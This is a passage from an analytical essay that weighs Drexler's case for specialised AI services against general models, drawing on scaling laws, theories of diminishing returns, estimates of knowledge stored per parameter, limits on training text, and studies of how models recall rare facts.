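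Drexler added that whatever mechanism joins skills inside one network should also be able to join separate services. The services could exchange embeddings, for example, and developers could fine-tune them together on tasks they often perform together. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language service behind a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers, all of which send back error signals to improve it. Shah broadly agreed but thought the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret. Services integrated this closely would share much of their training, and under a loose enough definition they would count as one system. The disagreement is then about how much integration is worthwhile, and the answer could vary between groups of fields.

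### How much generality is worth paying for?

Long before Drexler's report, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked how long the drawbacks of generality might delay software with skills as broad as a person's. *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997) appeared days after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Hanson thought the benefits of generality could be modest, since many people spend all day on a narrow task and never use most of their abilities. He argued that more general software would run more slowly and take longer to write, test and maintain, and that programmers would also have to write down the vast store of common sense that people rely on. He concluded that people might go on doing the most general reasoning for a long time, while computers did routine work.

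Pretraining has removed much of the work of giving a system common sense, because networks learn a great deal of it from text that people wrote for other reasons. The costs of running and testing a general system remain.

Participants in a forum discussion of Drexler's proposal considered a similar trade-off. One thought the proposal implied that general services would give poorer returns than specialised ones. Another replied that this depended on what "general" meant. They argued that a system with a broad understanding of the world, but used only for surgery, would do worse than one specialised for surgery. But they also pointed out that Google Translate uses neural networks trained end to end instead of more specialised methods that first work out a sentence's grammar. On this view, Drexler's proposal implies poor returns on systems that do every task, but good returns on general components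 that developers can use to build many systems.

The surgery example seems right if the only choices are an untuned general model and a model trained for surgery. But developers could also start with a general model and train a copy for surgery. The broad training would already be paid for, and the knowledge from it might help when an operation goes wrong in an unusual way. Whether the copy should keep all its knowledge of tax law depends mainly on how much that knowledge adds to the cost of running the copy.

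*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) uses a different medical comparison to criticise the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones. Nobody would give a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The analogy is imperfect, because a general model might have had all the ophthalmologist's training. But it does show why testing matters, since a hospital would need evidence that the model was skilled in eye surgery, however well it did in other fields. Specialised models may be easier to test, which is a reason to use them even if returns to breadth don't diminish.

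Hanson returned to the subject in 2019 with *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler and his critics. A lumpy service is one that covers many tasks because splitting it up would be much less efficient. Hanson compared this to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to make things that need close coordination with their main business or are hard to write a contract for. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms, but Hanson reports that most scholars today don't expect this even without regulation. He thought Drexler's critics were making a similar mistake about AI, and that systems of much larger scope would need much more internal structure.

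The comparison with firms is useful because it allows for services of many sizes. But some limits on the size of firms come from managing employees who have their own interests and can't copy their knowledge to one another. These limits may be much weaker for networks. Hanson's prediction about internal structure could also be correct without separate models, since a single network can have a lot of structure.

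### What evidence would test the argument?

Drexler's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, particularly the claim that the penalty for combining loosely related fields in one system grows as the system covers more of them. A short working life and the need to teach every individual separately explain much of human specialisation, but they don't create this penalty in networks. Limited capacity, interference during training, or the extra computation needed to run a network larger than the task requires might create it. The most direct test is to compare a general model with specialists at equal total computation.

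A commenter on Shah's summary, lemonhope, proposed a way to test the second premise as well. An experimenter would train two networks on different tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, and let training adjust connections between their internal layers. If the connections stayed weak, learning one task would seem to help little with the other. Strong connections would be harder to interpret, so the experimenter should also cut them and see whether either network gets worse at its task.

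Neither experiment covers work that combines several fields. To test such work, researchers could give the same cases to one general model and to a team of specialist models, counting the computation spent on messages between the specialists as part of the team's budget. *Cognitive Cells* proposes a related experiment, which compares many copies of a small model with one large model at equal running cost, across a range of budgets. Because the copies all have the same training, this would show when dividing the work helps, but not whether dividing the knowledge also helps. That would require a separate comparison with specialist models.

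## Why do gains shrink as a model learns more?

How a general model compares with a set of specialists depends on how much additional computation improves each of them. Researchers have repeatedly found that each additional unit of computation lowers a language model's loss by less than the one before. Specialists' gains shrink too, and whether a general model's gains shrink more depends partly on the cause.

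### How loss falls with computation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 dense models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

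L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the loss from the model's limited size, and would remain however long developers trained the model. B/D^b is the loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, but never reach zero.

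The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the points in a graph and fitted the formula again. The original team then confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Any computing budget C has a best split between a larger model and more text. With C ≈ 6 × N × D, the corrected formula gives the following.

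| Computation (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.14 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.16 and the second by about 0.03. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 10.0% to 11.8% with the first increase, and from 14.8% to 15.3% with the second. The second increase takes ten thousand times as much compute as the first. The last two rows go far beyond the runs behind the formula, so they are only illustrative.

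Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so the absolute gains shrink as less of that loss is left. But E, the loss a perfect predictor would still have, is an estimate, because nobody has trained such a predictor. The estimate was 1.69 in the first fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. That difference is about twice the loss above E that the corrected formula predicts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the formula is a poor guide to how close the largest models are to the limit.

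### What has changed since 2022?

Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had earlier favoured using most of any additional computation to make models larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that Hoffmann's 2022 paper could be read as giving three different parameter counts for its models, which differed by up to 15.2%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 under all three.

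This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it isn't optimal for any other purpose. A smaller model costs less to run, so developers who expect many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

The 2022 formula is least accurate for models like this, whose size and training data are far out of balance. It treats the benefit of additional text as the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models gain more from additional text, and proposed

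L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

which reduces to the older formula when k is 1. The new formula cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. For the largest runs, which they had kept out of the fit, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% in one set of experiments but only from 2.46% to 2.31% in the other.

Videau and colleagues also report that the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the largest budgets. The ratio of 20 may therefore be less secure than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, since they varied the parameter counts but kept the older formula. This difference matters a great deal for planning a training run but has little bearing on diminishing returns, because under the new formula, too, each tenfold increase in a well-divided budget removes a constant share of the loss above E.

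### Common knowledge first

These formulas describe the slowdown but don't explain it. One explanation is that models learn the most widely used knowledge first and have only rarer and rarer knowledge left to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory with three assumptions:

1. Knowledge and skills come in separate units, which a network has either learned or not. A unit might be a single fact, or the ability to continue a numbered list.
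2. Networks learn the units in order of how often they help with predictions.
3. This frequency falls as a power of the unit's rank.

To see what follows, number the units from the most frequent to the least. The share of predictions that need unit k is

p_k = k^(−z) / Z,

where z is the rank exponent, which must be greater than 1, and Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that every prediction needs exactly one unit, and that learning this unit lowers the loss on that prediction by a fixed amount g. Once a network has learned the first n units, the loss it could still remove is

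R(n) = g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

R(n) ≈ g / (Z × (z − 1)) × n^(−(z − 1)).

If z is 1.24, the remaining loss falls as n^(−0.24), where n is the number of units in the network. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many units. For example, the first 1,000 units would cover about 83% of all predictions, and the network would need another 17,000 to cover half of the rest. The 18,000th unit applies to about 1/36 as many predictions as the 1,000th.

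If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, halving the remaining loss takes a network 18 times as large. If a unit has to appear in the training text some minimum number of times before the network learns it, halving the loss also takes 36 times as much text, because the rarest unit the network has to learn is then 36 times rarer.

Grammar, common words and simple arithmetic help in nearly every field, so a network learns them early. The units it learns later are ones that few texts need, such as the filing rules of a small jurisdiction or the conditions for an unusual chemical reaction. A large general model therefore uses most of its additional capacity on small fields and the obscure parts of large ones, and each unit it adds barely changes the average loss. This is perhaps the clearest way to make sense of Drexler's prediction.

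It is less clear that specialists would do better. A network trained only on chemistry journals would learn an unusual reaction sooner than one trained on the web, where the reaction is much rarer. But in this theory, learning depends on the number of examples, not their share of the training text, and a general model whose training included the same journals would see just as many examples. The general model would need more room to hold the units of every other field, while the specialists would each have to learn grammar and arithmetic separately. The theory alone doesn't settle which disadvantage is greater, because it doesn't specify how many units the fields share.

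### How good is the theory?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task built to satisfy the third assumption. The task had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies fell as a power law of their rank, with an exponent of 1.4. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law, at least when the data have the right structure.

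Real text fits this explanation less neatly. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. As the models got larger, the loss on some tokens dropped all at once, but on most tokens it improved at several different sizes. Most predictions may draw on several units, or there may be no units and learning may simply be gradual, which the researchers acknowledge might be the simpler account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a compromise in which networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. This model gives the same exponents, so the explanation may hold even if units aren't learned suddenly.

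The rank exponent of 1.24 comes from an attempt to find the units inside the smallest Pythia model. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that this model predicted confidently, and grouped together tokens that would have changed its parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of about 1.24, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

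An error of 0.2 in the exponent greatly changes the prediction. The way Pythia's loss fell with size implied an exponent of 1.083, which is within the margin of error, but a network would then need about 4,200 times as many units to halve the remaining loss, rather than 18 times. The model-size exponent in the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues would imply a higher rank exponent, about 1.35, and a factor of about 7. The estimates probably differ partly because the Pythia figure seems to treat the whole loss as removable, while the formula sets some of it aside as E. The factor of 18 is best taken as an example of how the theory works.

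Some support for 1.24 comes from a very different source. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ranked 65,026 concepts in a catalogue of research by the number of scholarly works on each, and found exponents of 1.23 and 1.24. They call the agreement strikingly close, but it could easily be a coincidence, given how uncertain the earlier figure is. The number of papers about a concept also isn't the same as how often a network needs a skill.

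They also found that the exponent varies across the catalogue, from about 1.0 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among niche topics. If training text has a similar pattern, and a network needs a minimum number of examples of each unit, then learning twice as many units takes about 2.4 times as much text where the exponent is 1.24, but 8 times as much where it is 3. Returns would then shrink considerably faster among the most obscure topics than the simple theory predicts. Developers can counter this by collecting more text on those topics or repeating what they have, but there may be little more to collect.

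One of the theory's predictions now looks wrong. If the loss falls with model size as N^(−x), it should fall more slowly with data, as D^(−x/(1+x)). The first fit by Hoffmann and colleagues had a size exponent of 0.34 and a data exponent of 0.28, roughly as predicted. In the corrected fit, the size exponent is 0.35, so the data exponent should be about 0.26, but it is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. Networks trained on the artificial task also learned faster with additional training than predicted.

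The theory also treats units as independent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy in which some units build on others could be more realistic. A network that already knew chemistry might then learn biochemistry easily, and the returns to breadth would shrink more slowly than the frequencies alone imply. The theory gives a plausible reason why broad models improve more slowly as they learn more, but it is not reliable enough to predict by how much.

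### Do smaller gains in loss mean smaller gains in value?

The average loss weights knowledge by how often it appears in text, which may have little to do with how useful it is. A dangerous interaction between two uncommon drugs might affect one token in ten million. Learning this would barely change the loss, but a hospital might value it more than a slight improvement in predicting punctuation. Plenty of other rare knowledge is useless, such as the serial numbers of discontinued printers. The shrinking gains in loss could therefore understate or overstate the value of adding more fields.

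A lower average loss in predicting text doesn't guarantee better answers in every field. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with Gopher, an older DeepMind model four times the size. Chinchilla predicted text better in all 19 collections they tried, and its average score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was more than seven percentage points higher. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including econometrics and college mathematics, though some of these reversals may be due to chance.

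A second reason to separate loss from value is that small improvements compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task that a model finishes with probability s,

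H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 90% accurate per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy it can manage 69 steps at the same success rate, and at 99.9% about 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words with a number attached to each. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't appear to diminish, although each family had at most four sizes to compare.

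Accuracy also fell during a run, which violates the formula's assumption that p is constant. When the experimenters inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes afterwards. Increasing a model's size didn't prevent this, but letting models reason at length before each answer did. On many real tasks, models can also notice and repair mistakes, which helps them but isn't included in the formula. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

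The compounding argument is persuasive about why tests of single steps mislead, but weaker as an argument that returns to computation don't diminish. When mistakes are rare, the feasible task length, H, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Suppose errors fell at the same rate as the loss above E. Ten times the computation would then remove about a third of the errors and make the feasible task about 50% longer. A model that could manage 100 steps would reach about 150, then 230, then 340, with each increase requiring ten times as much computation as the last. Unlike the gains in loss, these gains get larger, but they grow far more slowly than the computation required. Real error rates could fall much faster than the loss, which would make the returns better.

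Compounding errors strengthen the case for breadth in work that combines fields. A drug patent case might involve 90 steps of ordinary legal work, which a model performs at 99.9% accuracy, and 10 steps of obscure chemistry, which it performs at 90%. The model would complete the whole case about 32% of the time. Raising its accuracy on the legal steps to 99.99% would increase this to only 35%, but raising its accuracy on the chemistry to 99% would increase it to 83%. The chemistry might decide whether the case succeeds even if it accounts for a tiny share of the training text and of the average loss. Becker and Murphy's assumption that a team's output is only as good as its worst-performed task has a similar effect.

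### Returns per year

AI systems have improved quickly in the past few years, even though each extra unit of computation lowers the loss by less. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that models complete 50% of the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Sinha and colleagues cite its finding that this task length was doubling about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

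Such measurements show returns per year, and each year brings both larger budgets and better methods. Chinchilla, for example, used about the same computation as Gopher but divided it better between parameters and text. According to the corrected formula, the best division would have reached Gopher's loss with half the computation.

Suppose, again for illustration, that developers triple their budgets every year and that better methods triple what each FLOP achieves. The combined effect is the same as using nine times the computation, which removes about 32% of the loss above E. Progress would look steady from year to year while both trends lasted, even though the returns to each additional FLOP kept diminishing. If budgets stopped growing, the yearly reduction would fall to about 18%.

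Someone forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2030 needs the returns per year. A developer deciding whether to add another field to a general model needs the returns per unit of computation, because the same money could train a specialist model instead. Specialist models also benefit from larger budgets and better training methods, so the rapid progress of general models doesn't by itself show that covering more fields now takes little extra computation.

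## How much of human knowledge can one network take in?

A developer who keeps adding fields to a general model could run short of parameters to store the knowledge, text that repeats each fact often enough for the network to learn it, or text that contains the knowledge at all. Drexler's appeal to the nature of training and computation is vague enough to cover any of these. The developer can buy more parameters and, to some extent, more repetition, but can't buy text that nobody has written.

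### How much fits in a parameter?

To measure how much a network has stored, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contained. Nobody knows this for real text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up millions of people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a complete record contains

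log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits,

where the factors are the numbers of possible values for the six items. The employer, for example, accounts for log₂ 263, or about 8 bits.

The researchers turned each record into short English biographies, varying the sentences and their order, and trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. They then measured the probability each network gave to the correct details. A network that gives somebody's correct employer a probability of 100% has stored all 8 bits, while one that gives all 263 employers the same probability has stored none. The researchers didn't count stock phrases such as "was born on".

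After training on each fact 1,000 times, the networks that stored the most held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the networks could use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half almost as well as they could complete the biographies.

A later estimate was higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. Each token carries 11 bits, and N sequences therefore contain 704 × N bits. The amount that a network has stored is

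704 × N + Σ log₂ p(token),

where the sum runs over every token and p is the probability that the network gave it. The sum is negative, and it reaches zero only if the network has memorised everything. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra digits held very little.

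The two experiments counted different things, which probably explains some of the gap. Morris and colleagues counted every token, and their networks only had to continue sequences exactly as they had appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the personal details, but their networks also had to learn English sentences and connect a name with its details however the biography was worded.

Newer work makes the English sentences look less important. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random facts with no sentences around them. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, like "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the smallest network that could learn a whole set of facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 repetitions of each. The network's width,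 the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They concluded that language models might hold much more than earlier estimates implied.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own count of all the parameters. Their networks kept a table with a separate row of parameters for every subject and object, so the table grew with the data. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects and objects, or about 700,000 bits. The network that learned it had about 316,000 parameters in the table and 4,617 outside it, which makes 2.2 bits per parameter overall. In another test they shrank the table by using only 96 subjects and 96 relations, but the network then had to be much wider, and it stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. The figure of about 2 bits per parameter therefore holds even with 40 times as much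 repetition as Allen-Zhu and Li used, at least for small networks and isolated facts.

Basareh and colleagues also tried sets in which some facts followed from others. For example, if you know who someone's mother is and who her mother is, you can work out who their grandmother is. Smaller networks could then learn the same number of facts, if the training settings were good enough. So a field with strong internal rules should take up less room in a network than its number of separate facts suggests.

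It is very uncertain how many bits all of human knowledge would take. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. They estimated that these texts total 20.5 billion words, which would mean less than 0.7 bits per word, but they didn't measure the knowledge in them. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024, as reported by Basareh and colleagues, that memorising Wikidata, a large database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That is more than a hundred times as many, a striking gap even though much of Wikidata would never appear in a textbook and Lu and colleagues assumed less repetition.

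Limited storage is a weak reason for building several models. A hundred specialists with 10 billion parameters each have as many parameters in total as one general model with a trillion, but they would probably use them less efficiently, since each has to store its own copy of grammar and other shared knowledge. A dense general model takes more compute to run than a specialist, but a mixture-of-experts model avoids much of the extra computation.

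Limited storage capacity may help a network generalise. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could store only about one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained small networks on web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they were full, and only then began to predict new text better. This may be because a full network can reduce its loss further only by using the same parameters for what many passages have in common.

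### How often does a network have to meet a fact?

The 2-bit figure applies to facts that appear about 1,000 times in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the number of appearances to 100, the networks that stored the most held about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass over the training text can supply these repetitions. Wikipedia, for example, might state the capital of the United States 1,000 times. Varied wording also helps. Networks that saw one fixed biography per person memorised the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning.

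Work on copying had already shown that repetition matters. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word, and that models were more likely to reproduce a passage when the text contained more copies of it. The experiments on random sequences show something similar. One network had memorised about 3.6 million bits of most datasets by the end of training, but only 1.98 million bits of the largest, which had 8 million sequences. The stated settings imply that it went through that set only about 250 times.

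Text that a network can't learn may also reduce how much it learns from other text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared or appeared only once. The networks learned practically nothing about these people, but when each fact in the useful biographies appeared 100 times, the networks' capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, the loss was much smaller. Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

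Specialist models may have an advantage here, because a developer can train them on a small, carefully chosen collection instead of the whole web. But the developer of a general model can also remove poor text, label the sources of the text, or repeat the best of it. The experiment is probably close to a worst case, because the useful and useless text looked exactly alike until Allen-Zhu and Li added the marker.

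### A trillion parameters full of biographies

To see whether room or repetition would run out first, suppose that a network with a trillion parameters trains on nothing but biographies of this kind. At 1 bit per parameter, it could hold

10¹² / 47.6 ≈ 21 billion records,

which is more than twice the number of people alive. It would have to meet each record about 100 times. If each telling takes 50 tokens, the training text would need

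21 billion × 100 × 50 ≈ 105 trillion tokens.

Developers of open models have reported training on roughly 2 to 36 trillion tokens. Even 36 trillion tokens would be enough to show the network only about 7 billion records 100 times each, a third of what it could hold with that much repetition. Filling the network to 2 bits per parameter would require showing it 42 billion records 1,000 times each, or about 2,100 trillion tokens.

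The example assumes that the capacity figures apply to a network 2,000 times the size of the largest one Allen-Zhu and Li trained. Fifty tokens per telling is also rather low, since the sample biography in their paper has 54 words and many words take more than one token. Most importantly, real text spreads its repetitions unevenly, describing a few people millions of times and most people hardly at all.

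By the same calculation, about 105 training tokens per parameter are enough to store 1 bit in each, and 2,100 are enough for 2 bits. The smaller Llama 3 model, with 1,875 tokens per parameter, could therefore come fairly close to filling its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 20 tokens per parameter, which would provide enough repetition to store only about 0.2 bits in each. A very large general model trained that way would have too little repetition to use most of its capacity.

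Developers can produce some of the missing repetitions by rewriting text. Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write each biography in 40 ways, and networks trained on these versions for 25 passes stored nearly as much as before. Developers could rewrite rare documents in the same way, though the rewriting model sometimes adds irrelevant or false details. The main requirement is then computation. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 105 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

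### What isn't in the text

Rewriting only repeats what somebody has already written. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Under the assumptions of the biography example, 300 trillion tokens could fill nearly 3 trillion parameters at 1 bit each. Real text would fill far fewer because much of it repeats the same well-known things.

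Public text also leaves out a lot of what people know. A surgeon knows how hard to pull on a suture, and a machinist may recognise a worn cutting tool by its sound, but neither could put all of this into words. Recordings of people at work might capture some of it. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how much knowledge is unwritten, so nobody can say what share of human knowledge even a perfect model of text would cover.

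Other knowledge is written down but private, such as medical records, failed experiments at drug companies, and the drafts behind a negotiated contract. A general model could learn from these documents as easily as from any others, but their owners have good reasons to withhold them. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that copies its training data verbatim can expose private information. A hospital might still allow training on its records if it controlled the model and outsiders couldn't use it. If many organisations did this, the result would be many specialist models, even if one network could in principle learn all the same material.

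A trained network's parameters stay the same until someone trains it further, so they can't include a court ruling from last week. A specialist network has the same limitation, though it may take less computation to update because it is smaller.

### How well do models recall rare knowledge?

Tests of real models suggest that making them larger improves their knowledge of obscure subjects, even if the largest models are short of repetitions. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more of the training documents mentioned the relevant person or thing. In one family of models, accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

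Smith and colleagues measured both effects together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference, and a language model judged its relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave a measure of quality between 0 and 1. For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

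quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for very negative inputs, climbs through the middle and flattens out near 1.

Model size and topic frequency together explained about 60% of the variation in quality. Differences in training presumably explain some of the rest, since models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23.

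The formula implies that a model needs to be roughly twice as large (10^(0.46/1.48)) to recall a topic equally well if the topic has a tenth as many works. Recalling rural school dropout as well as climate change takes a model about 26 times as large. A model with 15 billion parameters should therefore score about 0.35 on climate change, about the same as a model with 405 billion parameters on rural school dropout.

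Each tenfold drop in documentation requires a doubling in model size, and thinly documented topics are the most numerous. The largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimated that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The constants they report give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range of the data.

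The comparison between topics isn't quite fair, though. Ten references make up almost a third of the literature on rural school dropout, but on climate change a model can name ten of the most famous papers out of more than a million. It could therefore score 0.90 on climate change and still be ignorant of nearly everything written about it. It is also unclear whether the same curve would describe facts other than references, or topics in languages other than English.

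Smith and colleagues explain the curve with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with N dimensions has room for only N directions at right angles to one another. If a network gives each concept its own direction and has more than N concepts, some directions must overlap. Looking up one concept then also brings up a little of the others, which acts as noise. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√N in size, or 0.01 when N is 10,000. On this account, a network recalls a concept when

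s(f) > 1/√N,

where s is the strength of the concept's signal, which increases with its frequency f in the training text. If the signal is proportional to frequency, a network with four times as many dimensions has half the noise and can recall concepts that are half as common.

This would explain why enlarging a network helps even if the text stays the same, because a weaker signal is then enough. The references that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, which fits this explanation. But the explanation relies on particular assumptions about how size, frequency and signal strength are related, which the study couldn't test separately. Smith and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

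*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026, not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested models on a wider range of facts. Its 1,400 questions span seven levels of obscurity and cover such things as the founding years of museums and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Even the largest model couldn't reliably describe the work of researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

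The fit may look better than it should because, while choosing the questions, Li discarded any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Some of those were probably ambiguous, but removing them all would strengthen the relationship between size and accuracy even if part of that relationship were noise.

Li's comparison of models over time is more relevant to Drexler's claim. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, and one published estimate is that ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. If knowledge of rare facts had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 dated models, it rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that a network can learn to reason more efficiently, but has to store a fact such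 as a founding year in full. How many obscure facts a model knows may therefore depend much more on its size than on the better methods behind recent rapid progress.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) seems to offer only weak evidence for the claim that knowledge stops improving altogether as models get larger. It reported that scores on a knowledge test stayed at 19% to 20% while models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although their loss kept falling. The experiments dated from January 2024 and covered only OPT and Pythia, two older model families. The test consisted of mathematics questions from MMLU, which require working out an answer as well as remembering facts, and guessing would have scored 25% because each question had four options. The measurements also seem unreliable, because two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on a test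 with the same name in a second experiment in the paper.

This is very weak evidence for a ceiling. Later models of the same general type do far better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores about 73% on the full MMLU. Marín acknowledges the results might not apply beyond the two families. The tests by Smith and colleagues and by Li show slow gains on obscure facts, but no size at which the gains stop.

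### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even in an enormous model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that a training text mentions birthdays a million times, and that 200,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If another mention came from the same source, the chance that it would concern somebody new is roughly

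(facts that appear exactly once) / (all mentions) = 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20%.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of people who appear only once in a text to estimate how much the text has missed. If nearly everyone appears many times, the text has probably covered almost everyone it could have. If many people appear only once, it must have missed many others. A model can't know the birthdays of the people who were missed, and a guess will almost always be wrong, so a model that always gives an answer should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong. The model might well have memorised the facts that appear once, which only indicate how many others are missing.

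Adding parameters doesn't lower this bound. Building specialist models doesn't either, unless their developers find additional text. How often a fact appears in the training text falls as a power of its rank, so obscure parts of a field should have an especially large share of facts that appear only once. Models will tend to make the most errors there.

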